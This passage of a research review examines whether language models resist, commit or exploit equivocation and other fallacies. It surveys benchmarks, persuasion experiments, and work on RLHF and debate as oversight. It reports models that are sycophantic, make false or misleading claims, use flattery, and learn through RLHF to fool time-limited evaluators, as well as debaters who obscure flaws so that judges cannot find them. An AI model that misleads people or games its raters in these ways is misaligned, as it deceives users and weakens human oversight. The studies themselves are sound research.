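To see whether step-by-step thinking helps GPT-4 resist fallacies, Shen and colleagues retested it on one set of questions with a prompt telling it to think that way. Its scores rose by 7 to 13 points for most fallacies, with the largest gain against the straw man, but fell by about two points for appeals to authority. GPT-4 had started at 65% against equivocation on these questions, so even a 13-point gain would leave it wrong on more than a fifth of them. The prompt also told the model to choose an option without explanation, so it is hard to know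 how much it reasoned before answering.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested much newer models as judges of legal disputes, using 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. In one experiment, a model first decided a case from the facts alone and then read an argument GPT-5.1 had written for the other side. Sometimes the prompt also included the model's own earlier decision. The table shows how often six of the models changed their decision, with less and more reasoning.

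| Model | Argument only: less reasoning | Argument only: more reasoning | With its earlier decision: less reasoning | With its earlier decision: more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 11% | 66% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 76% | 74% | 59% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 93% | 65% | 69% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82% | 70% | 77% | 53% |

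Across ten pairs of models and three measures, the version with more reasoning was less persuadable in 19 of 30 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis call these differences small and inconsistent. The choice of model mattered far more. GPT-5.1 changed its decision in fewer than a fifth of the trials, while the smaller GPT-5 nano did so in more than half, whatever the reasoning setting.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted an argument well when it was presented on its own, but gave in more than half the time when the prompt included the model's earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, since the argument then comes from a user who disagrees with the model. LoFa also tests models in a running conversation, so a model like this could do badly on it even if it evaluates arguments well. An author who wants a model's opinion of an objection might do better to start a new conversation than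 to argue with its previous answer.

None of these changes is clearly a mistake. The cases have no agreed answer, and nobody planted fallacies in the arguments, so the lowest rate in the table isn't necessarily the best.

A second experiment shows that a low rate can be misleading. Each judge read arguments for both sides, written by different models, and Suttle and Lillis measured how much its decisions depended on which model had argued for which side. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning seemed the least persuadable of the 20 judges, but this was because it could not tell the stronger argument from the weaker one. In a follow-up test, its decision changed in 58% of trials when the two sides swapped places, and it was among the most easily persuaded judges when it was given only one side.

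### The missing control

To find out whether equivocation itself changes a model's answers, an experiment needs arguments that contain the same invented facts but keep the meaning of the key word fixed. The full design would have four versions of each argument, similar in length and tone and all supporting the same wrong answer. For the World Cup question, they might look like this:

| | No invented facts | Invented facts |
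|---|---|---|
| "Host" keeps its meaning | Insists at length that Brazil is the host | Cites a made-up announcement that the tournament has moved to Brazil |
| "Host" changes meaning | Says Brazil's football culture makes it the true host | Says the same and cites the made-up announcement |

Suppose a model gave the wrong answer 10% of the time in the top left cell and 40% in the top right. If the bottom row were also 10% and 40%, the change of meaning would have no effect, and a LoFa-style test would wrongly attribute errors caused by the invented facts to equivocation. If the bottom row were 30% and 60%, the change of meaning would add 20 points whether or not the invented facts were present.

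The experimenters should give every model all four versions in separate conversations, using questions that all the models can answer. They should count "don't know" separately from a correct answer. They should also include questions that the model initially gets wrong, followed by a sound argument for the right answer, to identify models that never change their answers.

Half of the arguments that change the meaning of "host" should do so openly, as LoFa's do, and half without announcing it. After the model gives its final answer, the experimenters could ask it to explain its choice, without mentioning fallacies or ambiguity. A model that kept the right answer and pointed out the two meanings would have both recognised and resisted the equivocation. A model that answered "Qatar" only because it remembered the fact would have resisted the equivocation too, but it might not resist one whose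 conclusion it couldn't check.

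## Whether models commit fallacies in their own reasoning

A model that isn't fooled by other people's equivocations may still equivocate in its own writing. Models can easily write an equivocation on request, but that is weak evidence of how often they do it by accident. When GPT-4 checked arguments written without any request for fallacies, it found many hasty generalisations and hardly any equivocations, though most of the arguments were so short that a word was unlikely to change meaning. Models often make the same mistakes as people on deduction puzzles. None of these studies tracks a term through a long piece of writing, where an unnoticed change of meaning would probably do the most damage.

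### Fallacies written on request

Xu and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 a definition and some examples of each type of fallacy and asked it to write fallacious sentences. GPT-4o then scored each sentence from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the intended type. For 11 of the 14 types, the average scores were only 1.78 to 2.60, but the researchers judged that this simple request worked well for equivocation.

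They attribute this to "shallow lexical cues". A model that has learned that "pound" is both a currency and a weight can build a joke on the word without much reasoning. This explanation fits puns, but not arguments that depend on closely related senses of a word, such as "equality".

The models that wrote the arguments for LoFa, the benchmark of resistance to fallacies, had a harder task because each equivocation had to support a particular false answer. Shen and colleagues had an annotator model choose which of the ten fallacies best fitted each argument. If it didn't choose the intended fallacy, the writing model had to try again. The finished dataset has equivocations for 1,935 of its 1,952 questions, slightly fewer than for any other fallacy.

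The annotator agreed with a panel of five people over 95% of the time. However, it accepted some arguments that openly redefine a word, such as those about the World Cup, although the benchmark defines equivocation as a change of meaning without warning. Other arguments are subtler than a pun. In one, the model argues that oxygen is not the most abundant element in the Earth's crust because pure oxygen is rare in minerals. The question was about oxygen in any form, including the oxygen in rock, so the meaning of "oxygen" has shifted from the element to the uncombined substance. A model can therefore write an equivocation on two close senses of a word, at least when it is defending a false conclusion.

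### Fallacies nobody asked for

In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) asked models to argue one side of a topic, such as whether to ban factory farming. GPT-4 then checked each argument for 13 types of fallacy. On 100 topics, it found fallacies in 21% of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5)'s arguments, 38% of Mistral 7B's and 55% of Llama-2 7B's.

When the prompt defined logical fallacies, gave two examples and told the model to avoid them, these rates fell to 14%, 18% and 21%. More than half of Llama-2's fallacies had been circular reasoning, and most of those disappeared. None of the arguments that GPT-4 flagged, with or without the warning, was an equivocation.

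These rates depend on GPT-4's judgement. To check it, Mouchel and colleagues showed GPT-4's labels to crowdworkers, three for each argument, and the majority agreed with 95.5% of them. In an earlier attempt, the workers had chosen the labels themselves, and at least two of the three agreed on only 47% of the arguments. People often accept a plausible label when they are shown one, so the 95.5% figure probably overstates GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 may also have been too strict, since the later GPT-4o often flagged sentences that contained no fallacy on SmartyPat-Bench.

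Mouchel and colleagues then tried to train Llama-2 and Mistral to avoid the fallacies. They first trained both models to imitate arguments of 5 to 20 words written by people. ChatGPT wrote four fallacious counterparts to each argument, 7,872 in all. The researchers then used the pairs for preference training, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in each pair and less likely to write the other.

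Ordinary preference training treats all fallacies alike. The new method, fallacy-informed preference optimisation (FIPO), adds a classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of an argument and predicts which fallacy it contains, if any. Training minimises the combined loss

L = L_pref + λ × L_class

L_class = −[w₀ log P(none | preferred argument) + wₖ log P(k | fallacious argument)]

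averaged over the pairs. L_pref is the usual preference loss, k is the type of fallacy, and P is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The weight wₖ is the share of the training fallacies that are of type k, and w₀ equals the smallest of these shares. The researchers set λ to 0.3, because higher values reduced fallacies further but made the arguments worse. Mistakes about common fallacies therefore cost the model most, and the commonest was faulty generalisation, at 18%.

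The paper's main result is a reduction of "up to 17.5%", meaning 17.5 percentage points. GPT-4 flagged 34.5% of Llama-2's arguments as fallacious after the first stage of training and 17% after FIPO. For Mistral, the rate fell from 32.5% to 19.5%. The table breaks down Llama-2's results on 400 test arguments and on 100 topics from Debatepedia, a different collection.

| Share of Llama-2's arguments | Test set: before FIPO | Test set: after FIPO | Debatepedia: before FIPO | Debatepedia: after FIPO |
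|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty generalisation | 27.5% | 7% | 17% | 18% |
| Equivocation | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| All other fallacies | 6% | 10% | 41% | 25% |
| Total | 34.5% | 17% | 58% | 45% |

On the test set, the whole improvement came from fewer faulty generalisations, and the other fallacies became slightly more common. On Debatepedia topics, faulty generalisations didn't become less common, and the improvement came mostly from fewer irrelevant arguments. The model doesn't seem to have learned to avoid any one fallacy wherever it arises. When the researchers removed the weights that penalise common fallacies more heavily, the fallacy rate on the test set was 29% instead of 17%, which also suggests that much of the gain came from concentrating on the most common type.

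The starting rate of 34.5% is hard to interpret. Mouchel and colleagues assumed that the human arguments contained no fallacies, yet GPT-4 flagged as fallacious about a third of the arguments by a model trained to imitate them. Perhaps the model imitated them badly, or the human arguments were fallacious too, or GPT-4 called an argument a faulty generalisation whenever it lacked evidence, as 15-word arguments nearly always do. Running GPT-4 on the human arguments would help to distinguish these explanations.

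GPT-4 found equivocation in four of 400 arguments before FIPO and none after it. On Debatepedia, it found none in 100 before and two in 100 after. These counts don't show whether training had any effect. The low rate isn't very reassuring, because an argument of 5 to 20 words seldom uses its key term twice and GPT-4 may have missed some equivocations. Even if the true rate is 1%, an essay with 100 such arguments would contain one equivocation on average.

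### Mistakes in deduction

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models make the same reasoning mistakes as people. It used logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check, whereas whether an informal argument is fallacious is often a matter of opinion. The study drew on the erotetic ("to do with questions") theory of reasoning, which co-author Philipp Koralus helped to develop. The theory holds that people reason by raising questions and treating new information as answers to them.

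One of Koralus's examples has two premises:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

In one set of data, 60% of people said it follows from the two premises that Mary has an ace. It doesn't, because both premises are true if Sally has a king, John has a queen, Bill has a jack and Mary has no ace.

According to the theory, a reader treats the first premise as a question about which of two situations is the real one. The second premise looks like an answer because it mentions a king, as does the first situation, so the reader drops the second situation and concludes that Mary has an ace. But Sally's king isn't evidence against the second situation, which is compatible with any number of kings. The reader can correct the mistake by asking a further question, such as whether John might have a queen as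 well. Koralus proved that, in the limit, a reasoner who asks enough of these questions meets the normal standards of rationality.

A program called PyETR calculates what the theory predicts people will conclude from a set of premises. Richardson and colleagues used it to generate 383 problems for which the predicted conclusion is fallacious. They put the problems into invented settings, such as an alchemist's notes on "cosmic dust" and "vital mercury", so that models couldn't recall the answers. They asked the models what followed from the premises, if anything, and told them that possibly nothing did.

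The researchers gave the problems to 38 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7. They measured general capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models. The models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly on average, ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%. Accuracy showed almost no correlation with rating (rank correlation ρ = −0.04). But among the wrong answers, the share that matched the predicted human fallacy rose with the rating (ρ = 0.36, p = 0.027).

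Both results can hold if, for example, two models each get 200 problems wrong, and 40 of the weaker model's mistakes are the predicted ones, compared with 80 of the stronger model's. The stronger model would be wrong just as often, but more of its mistakes would resemble a person's.

A correlation of 0.36 allows many exceptions. Richardson and colleagues also found no significant relationship between a model's rating and its overall rate of fallacies, so their results don't show that better models commit more fallacies. The study doesn't identify the cause of the correlation either. Stronger models may have learned from more human text containing these mistakes, or training on human preferences may have made their reasoning more alike.

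The flat rate of correct answers is also less surprising than it seems. The test includes only problems that the theory predicts people will get wrong, so the score doesn't measure deduction in general. Any conclusion that follows from the premises counts as correct, so a model could score well by repeating a premise.

Models with similar ratings committed very different numbers of the predicted fallacies. Counts calculated from the published test statistics are about 25 for GPT-4.5, about 65 for ChatGPT-4o and nearly 90 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The count for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, is only two. This is limited evidence because it comes from one model, but current reasoning models may well avoid most of these fallacies.

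Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference but should affect the answers according to the theory. Someone who hears about Sally's king first has no question yet for that premise to answer, and is more likely to keep both situations in mind. Depending on the model, reversing the order turned between 20% and 88% of fallacies into correct answers, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. Some answers might have changed on a second run anyway, so comparing against a repeat in the original order would give a better estimate of the effect.

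A user can apply the same trick by asking a question twice with the premises in a different order. If the two answers differ on whether a conclusion follows, one of them is wrong. But the trick would probably not expose an equivocation, because an ambiguous word keeps both senses whichever premise comes first.

The mistake about Mary's ace is an error of deduction rather than equivocation, since "king" means the same thing throughout. But it resembles equivocation in that a repeated word makes two statements seem more closely connected than they are. Richardson and colleagues read through the models' answers and found that models often fixated on repeated objects and ignored the other alternatives. A model that links statements because they share a word might also link them when the word has changed its meaning, but this is a guess that these puzzles can't test.

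### Checking one's own steps

If models make such mistakes, they might be able to catch them by checking their own reasoning, a method called self-verification. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, built the FALLACIES dataset to test whether models can do this. The dataset has ten fallacious reasoning steps and ten correct ones for each of 232 types of fallacy. GPT-4 drafted the fallacious steps, and experts revised them, then corrected each one with as few changes as possible. The models had to say whether each step was correct.

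In late 2023, GPT-4 did best, with an accuracy of 87.7%. It scored 83.0% on the 15 types that involve ambiguity, its lowest result for any group of informal fallacies. Most other models also did worse on ambiguity than on the other informal groups. Naming and defining the fallacy to look for raised GPT-4's overall accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points and made most other models worse.

The study also explains why later papers disagree about whether formal or informal fallacies are harder for models. Most models were worse at detecting formal fallacies but usually did worse on informal ones when they had to name the type, so each view is right about one of the two tasks.

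Hong and colleagues point out that errors accumulate over a long argument. If a model judges each step correctly 87.7% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will judge all ten steps of an argument correctly 27% of the time (0.877¹⁰). With 83.0% accuracy per step, it will do so about 16% of the time.

Even these figures may overstate how well models check their own reasoning, because each model was checking steps it hadn't produced. A model may repeat its own oversights when it checks its work, and testing this requires mistakes the model made itself.

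### Following a term through an essay

To find out how often models equivocate in long texts, an experimenter could ask a model to define its key terms and then compare each later use with the definition. Suppose a model is writing about whether AI systems will resist being changed. It defines a goal as "an outcome that a system represents and plans to bring about". Several paragraphs later, it writes this (made-up) argument:

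- Training gives a language model the goal of predicting the next word.
- A system with a goal will resist changes that would stop it from reaching that goal.
- So a language model will resist changes to how it predicts words.

The second sentence fits the definition. The first is true if "goal" means what training rewards. Under the definition, though, it claims that the model represents good prediction as an outcome and makes plans to achieve it, and the writer has given no reason to believe that. The conclusion follows only if "goal" has the same sense in both sentences, so the argument equivocates.

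The experiment would use questions that require terms with closely related senses, such as "goal" or "deceive", and some control terms with only one sense. Each model would write several essays of about 3,000 words, and the instructions wouldn't mention ambiguity. To test whether writing definitions first itself makes the model more consistent, the model would define its terms before writing half of the essays and after writing the other half.

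Annotators would then read every use of each term in enough context to understand it. They would replace the term with its definition and decide whether the sentence still made the claim the writer seemed to be making. Where it didn't, they would check whether any conclusion depended on the two senses being the same. If an essay used "goal" 40 times and six uses didn't fit the definition, its drift rate would be 15%. If conclusions depended on the senses being the same in two of those six cases, the essay would contain two equivocations and four harmless changes of sense.

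If the model defined a goal vaguely, as "whatever a system tends towards", almost every use would fit, which could hide an equivocation. The annotators should therefore list the senses the term can have before they read the essay, and record any definition that covers more than one of them. They should also annotate at least part of the material without a model's help, since the models that Zhou and colleagues tested often identified a difference in meaning where there was none.

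The results would mean little without a comparison, so people should write essays on the same questions, and the annotators shouldn't know who wrote which essay. The experimenters should also plant changes in a term's meaning in a separate set of essays to find out how many the annotators miss. Where a model's reasoning is visible, the annotators could apply the same test to the reasoning and the final essay together, because a term might keep its meaning within each but change between them.

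Finally, each model would look for changes of sense in its own essays and in those of other models, without seeing the annotators' findings. If a model found 60% of the equivocations in other models' essays but only 20% of those in its own, an author who had drafted with one model should check the draft with a different one. If the two rates were about the same, the choice of checker would matter less.

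## Whether AI-written arguments persuade without being sound

An equivocation in a model's essay does little harm if readers notice it, but experiments on persuasion suggest they may not, because people often miss much plainer faults. In one set of experiments, models argued people into false beliefs about as effectively as they argued others out of them. The researchers checked facts but not reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the persuasion came from fallacies. It is also unclear how far ordinary training teaches models to mislead, because a later review reported major bugs in a prominent experiment on the question.

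### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their final ratings differed from those of a control group by an average of 9.4 points.

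Giving a model information about the person it was talking to raised its persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average. Rhetorical strategy mattered more. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

The methods that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

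| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| A second model, trained to predict changes of belief, chooses each reply | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 replaces GPT-4o from August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| The model trains on transcripts of persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| The prompt tells the model to make up information | −0.7 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |

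The bottom row suggests that false claims are not especially persuasive in themselves. This evidence is weak, though, because telling the model to make things up barely changed how often it did so. The trade-off more likely arises because models become less accurate when they make more claims. The most persuasive combination of methods produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Someone talking to the most persuasive models therefore heard roughly three times as many accurate claims as usual and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

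*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the previous study, compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinion 8.2 points further than randomly chosen online workers did. They also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

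To find out why the models won, the researchers limited some of them to the debaters' length and pace, with messages of about 55 words and a wait of about 92 seconds before each. Without these limits, the models wrote 294-word messages almost instantly. The limits cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the constrained models did no better than the debaters, who by then had received about eight hours of coaching.

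The researchers conclude that the number of claims accounts for much of the models' advantage. But it can't explain all of it. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they still made fewer than five. The constrained models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but persuaded people no better. The limits changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't separate their effects. For example, a reader who waits a minute and a half for each short message has more time to think of objections.

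Participants were bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

### Moving people towards true and false beliefs

Most policy questions have no agreed answer, so conspiracy theories are a better test of whether truth helps a persuader. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so a model arguing for one was nearly always promoting a falsehood. The table shows how far participants' belief moved in the direction the model argued, on a scale of 0 to 100.

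| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

Neither arguments for the theory nor arguments against it consistently changed belief more on average, except when the prompt required true claims. Very large changes of belief were more common when the model argued against the theory. When the researchers told a fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, to raise belief in the theories, it usually refused or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

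A model could have a large effect on belief without a high rate of false claims. Of the three newest models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief most, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Instructing the model to use only true claims cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds, partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations. In the rest, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. Costello and colleagues call this kind of persuasion paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for instance by leaving out context or arranging facts to suggest a false conclusion. The 64% may overstate the effect of paltering, because the model still made a few false claims and may have been more willing to argue for theories that had some facts in their favour.

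### Accurate premises and bad inferences

Equivocation, like paltering, can survive a fact-check of every claim. Here is a made-up argument about housing:

- The council built 500 affordable homes last year.
- Families on low incomes need affordable homes.
- So the council built 500 homes that meet these families' needs.

Suppose the council defines a home as "affordable" if the rent is at least a fifth below the local market rate. The first sentence is true in that sense, and the second is true if "affordable" means that the family can pay the rent. In an expensive city, a home could easily meet the first definition but not the second. A fact-checker who looked up each premise separately would find nothing wrong. An argument can also be valid but rely on an invented statistic.

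The main results of the persuasion experiments described so far don't report whether the arguments contained fallacies. Their accuracy scores therefore can't show how often the models equivocated or whether equivocation helped them persuade people.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) come closest to such coding in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered puzzles about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers, only one of them correct. They then discussed some of the puzzles with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, and sometimes another participant. GPT-5.5 then labelled 3,563 conversations for features such as flattery, false statements and misleading statements. The study defined a misleading statement as one that was technically true but encouraged the wrong answer,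 which would probably include many equivocations.

Models made misleading statements in 68% of conversations when they argued for a wrong answer and in 5% when they argued for a right one. After controlling for other features of the conversation, the odds of persuading someone who had disagreed were about 1.6 times higher when the model made misleading statements and 1.8 times higher when it used flattery. These are only correlations. A model may flatter someone because that person has started to agree, although flattery in the model's opening message also predicted persuasion.

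The result for misleading statements is less certain. Two human coders agreed only weakly about which statements were misleading (kappa = 0.36), and models almost always combined misleading statements with false ones. Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, so the study can't show whether true but misleading statements persuade people by themselves.

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) started with fallacious arguments, such as the claim that vaccines are useless because flu vaccines sometimes fail. A model made them more emotional by changing the wording or adding a sentence of storytelling or imagery. People had to say whether each argument was fallacious, name the fallacy and rate how convincing the argument was. They were worse at detecting the fallacies when the framing was emotional, even though the reasoning was the same. This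 gives some support to the worry that polished writing hides bad arguments.

### Training on human approval

The models in these experiments were mostly following instructions to persuade. A more troubling possibility is that a model learns to defend wrong answers when its developers only want it to be helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, creates an incentive for this. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict these ratings, and training makes the first model more likely to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

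Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities in RLHF. R* is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. R_human is the rating that a person with limited time gives the answer, and R_train is the prediction of that rating used in training. If a wrong answer looks right, R_human and R_train may both be 1 even though R* is 0, and training then rewards the answer as if it were correct. If convincing answers are easier to learn than correct ones, the model will get better at convincing people without getting more questions right.

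To test this, Wen and colleagues trained a small Llama model to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. One version of the reward was based on ratings of similar arguments, and another on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. In a separate experiment, evaluators had up to ten minutes to check computer programs.

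| Task | Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 percentage points |

Wen and colleagues call the figures in the last column false positive rates because the evaluators approved wrong answers, though for someone looking for flaws these are misses. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would have been wrong half the time, so the evaluators with the 58.5% rate did worse than chance. The trained models answered hardly any more questions correctly than they had before training.

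Evaluators reported that the trained model defended wrong answers by cherry-picking evidence, inventing evidence, and making arguments with subtle causal fallacies. This is one of the few signs that such training might encourage fallacies as well as false claims. But it comes from comments on the answers, and Wen and colleagues, in describing those comments, don't say how many fallacies there were before and after training.

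The results now look much less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed them in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

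The top row of the table from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments is separate evidence for that incentive. Choosing replies for their predicted effect on belief made models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. But those researchers were optimising for persuasion, whereas developers usually train models on whether people like the answers. Accuracy fell more between the two versions of GPT-4o, and that fall did come from a developer's own training, but OpenAI's methods aren't public, so training for approval may not have been the cause. The incentive exists, but nobody has reliably measured how much it affects models in ordinary training, or whether it increases equivocation.

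### Why two persuaders may be better than one

Supporters of debate reply that a persuasive model is dangerous mainly when no equally persuasive opponent is arguing against it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to the same question over several rounds. Judges reached more correct answers when the debaters were more persuasive, whereas they should have done worse if persuasion simply overpowered judgement.

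Both results could be right under a simple model. Suppose an argument for a false answer has persuasive strength *s*, which depends only on the speaker's skill, and an argument for a true answer has strength *s + t*, where *t* is the added strength from the answer being true.

- With one speaker, the judge accepts any answer whose impression exceeds some threshold. As *s* rises, more false answers get through.
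- With two equally skilled speakers on opposite sides, the judge compares *s + t* with *s*. The difference is *t*, however large *s* is.

The two sides' skill cancels out in a debate, so the effect of using better debaters depends on how *t*, the advantage of arguing for the true answer, changes as they improve. If they mainly get better at finding evidence, *t* grows and judges become more accurate, as Khan and colleagues found. But *t* shrinks and debate stops helping if they mainly get better at disguising weak steps in their arguments.

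Jones and colleagues' experiments provide some recent evidence about *t*, although each adviser argued alone. When participants were unsure of their original answer, GPT-4.5 persuaded 76% of them when arguing for the truth and 82% when arguing for a falsehood, a difference that could be due to chance. Truth helped more when participants were confident. Human advisers then succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%, a gap of borderline statistical significance. Truth may therefore help a skilled model less than it helps an ordinary person, but the study was too small to confirm this.

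Some false positions were hard to defend. One puzzle described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and asked on which day it would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and models assigned to argue for day 5 conceded in 54% of conversations. Overall, models abandoned false positions in 8% of conversations and true ones in one of 1,467. This fits the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, even when arguing for a falsehood. The researchers had dropped the sourdough puzzle before testing GPT-5, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes conceded on the remaining puzzles, so GPT-5 was probably better at sustaining a false position.

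The conspiracy experiments show that a second speaker can reverse the first speaker's persuasion. After standard or unrestricted GPT-4o had argued for a theory, another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. With the unrestricted model, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging for debate, but the researchers also told participants that the first model had misled them, and the first model had no chance to reply. In a real debate it would defend itself, perhaps by claiming to have meant an ambiguous word in a different sense, as the dishonest debaters in OpenAI's physics experiments did.

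Debate also requires two sides of about equal skill. An expert arguing alone against a model doesn't meet that condition, since even champion debaters persuaded fewer people than the models did. In Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, too, some judges' decisions depended heavily on which model argued which side.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Equal skill doesn't help an honest debater who knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a precise version of this problem, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater splits a question into many smaller ones and answers each. Exactly one answer is wrong, but neither debater can work out which one in a reasonable amount of time.

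For example, suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. In fact the number is the product of two large primes, so exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false. The opponent can use the Miller–Rabin test to find out quickly that the number isn't prime. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such a number, so the opponent can't say which claim is false. If it has to challenge one, it has a one in a thousand chance of choosing the right one.

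Here the judge could run the test. Most arguments can't be checked that way, and an honest debater may have only a strong impression that the conclusion doesn't follow. A judge can't distinguish that from a dishonest debater raising vague doubts about a sound argument.

The proposed remedy lets the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. In the example, the opponent could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9% and still reject the conclusion, which needs all of them to be true. To win, the dishonest debater would, roughly speaking, have to show that one of these estimates is wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the mistake is either. This is a theoretical argument about idealised debaters, and people may find it hard to reject a conclusion when every step towards it looks nearly certain.

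Most equivocations can be shown by pointing to one word in two sentences, but this is harder when the meaning drifts gradually. An essay might begin by calling a model's training target its "goal", then use the word for what the model's behaviour tends towards, then for what the model acts as if it wants, and finally for what it consciously plans to achieve. Each sense is close to the one before, so a reader might accept every step, and a critic will find it hard to say where the meaning changed. A critic who remembers how the essay began can instead ask whether the evidence for the first sentence supports the last.

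### Testing arguments without an answer key

In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants began with the right answer and were 95% confident in it on average. An AI adviser that had argued for the wrong answer in every earlier conversation still changed the minds of 48% of those who never learned the correct answers, but only 21% of those who learned the correct answer after each conversation. In philosophy and much of AI safety, readers can't get that kind of feedback, and an experiment can't score them on whether they reach the right conclusion.

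A study can test whether readers respond to the quality of an argument. Researchers would write matched pairs of sound and equivocal arguments, and each reader would rate their agreement with the conclusion before and after reading one version. If agreement rose by 10 points after the sound version and 8 after the equivocal one, soundness would account for 2 points of the increase.

The researchers would then have a model rewrite both versions to be as persuasive as possible without changing the facts or the inferences. If each version then raised agreement by 15 points, rewriting would have removed the sound version's advantage, as the pessimists expect. In a further condition, a second model would criticise the argument and the first would defend it. Supporters of debate should expect the sound version's advantage to return, and to grow as both models become more capable. The researchers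 should repeat the test with the change of meaning spread over several steps, because a debate that exposes a sudden shift might miss a gradual one.

Researchers could test what training for approval teaches a model to do by itself, which experiments with planted flaws can't show. They would train two copies of one model on conceptual essays, one using ratings from readers with ten minutes per essay and the other using ratings from specialists with several days. A separate panel would then look for equivocations and factual errors in new essays from both copies and the original model, without knowing which model wrote each essay. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for approval concentrates errors where reviewers miss them. If so, equivocations should make up a larger share of the errors from the copy trained on quick ratings than of the original's. If the copy trained by specialists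 showed no such change, hurried judgement would be the cause, and developers could reduce the problem by paying for slower ratings. If both copies equivocated more, training on even careful approval would be unsafe.

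## How well models judge arguments in philosophy and AI safety

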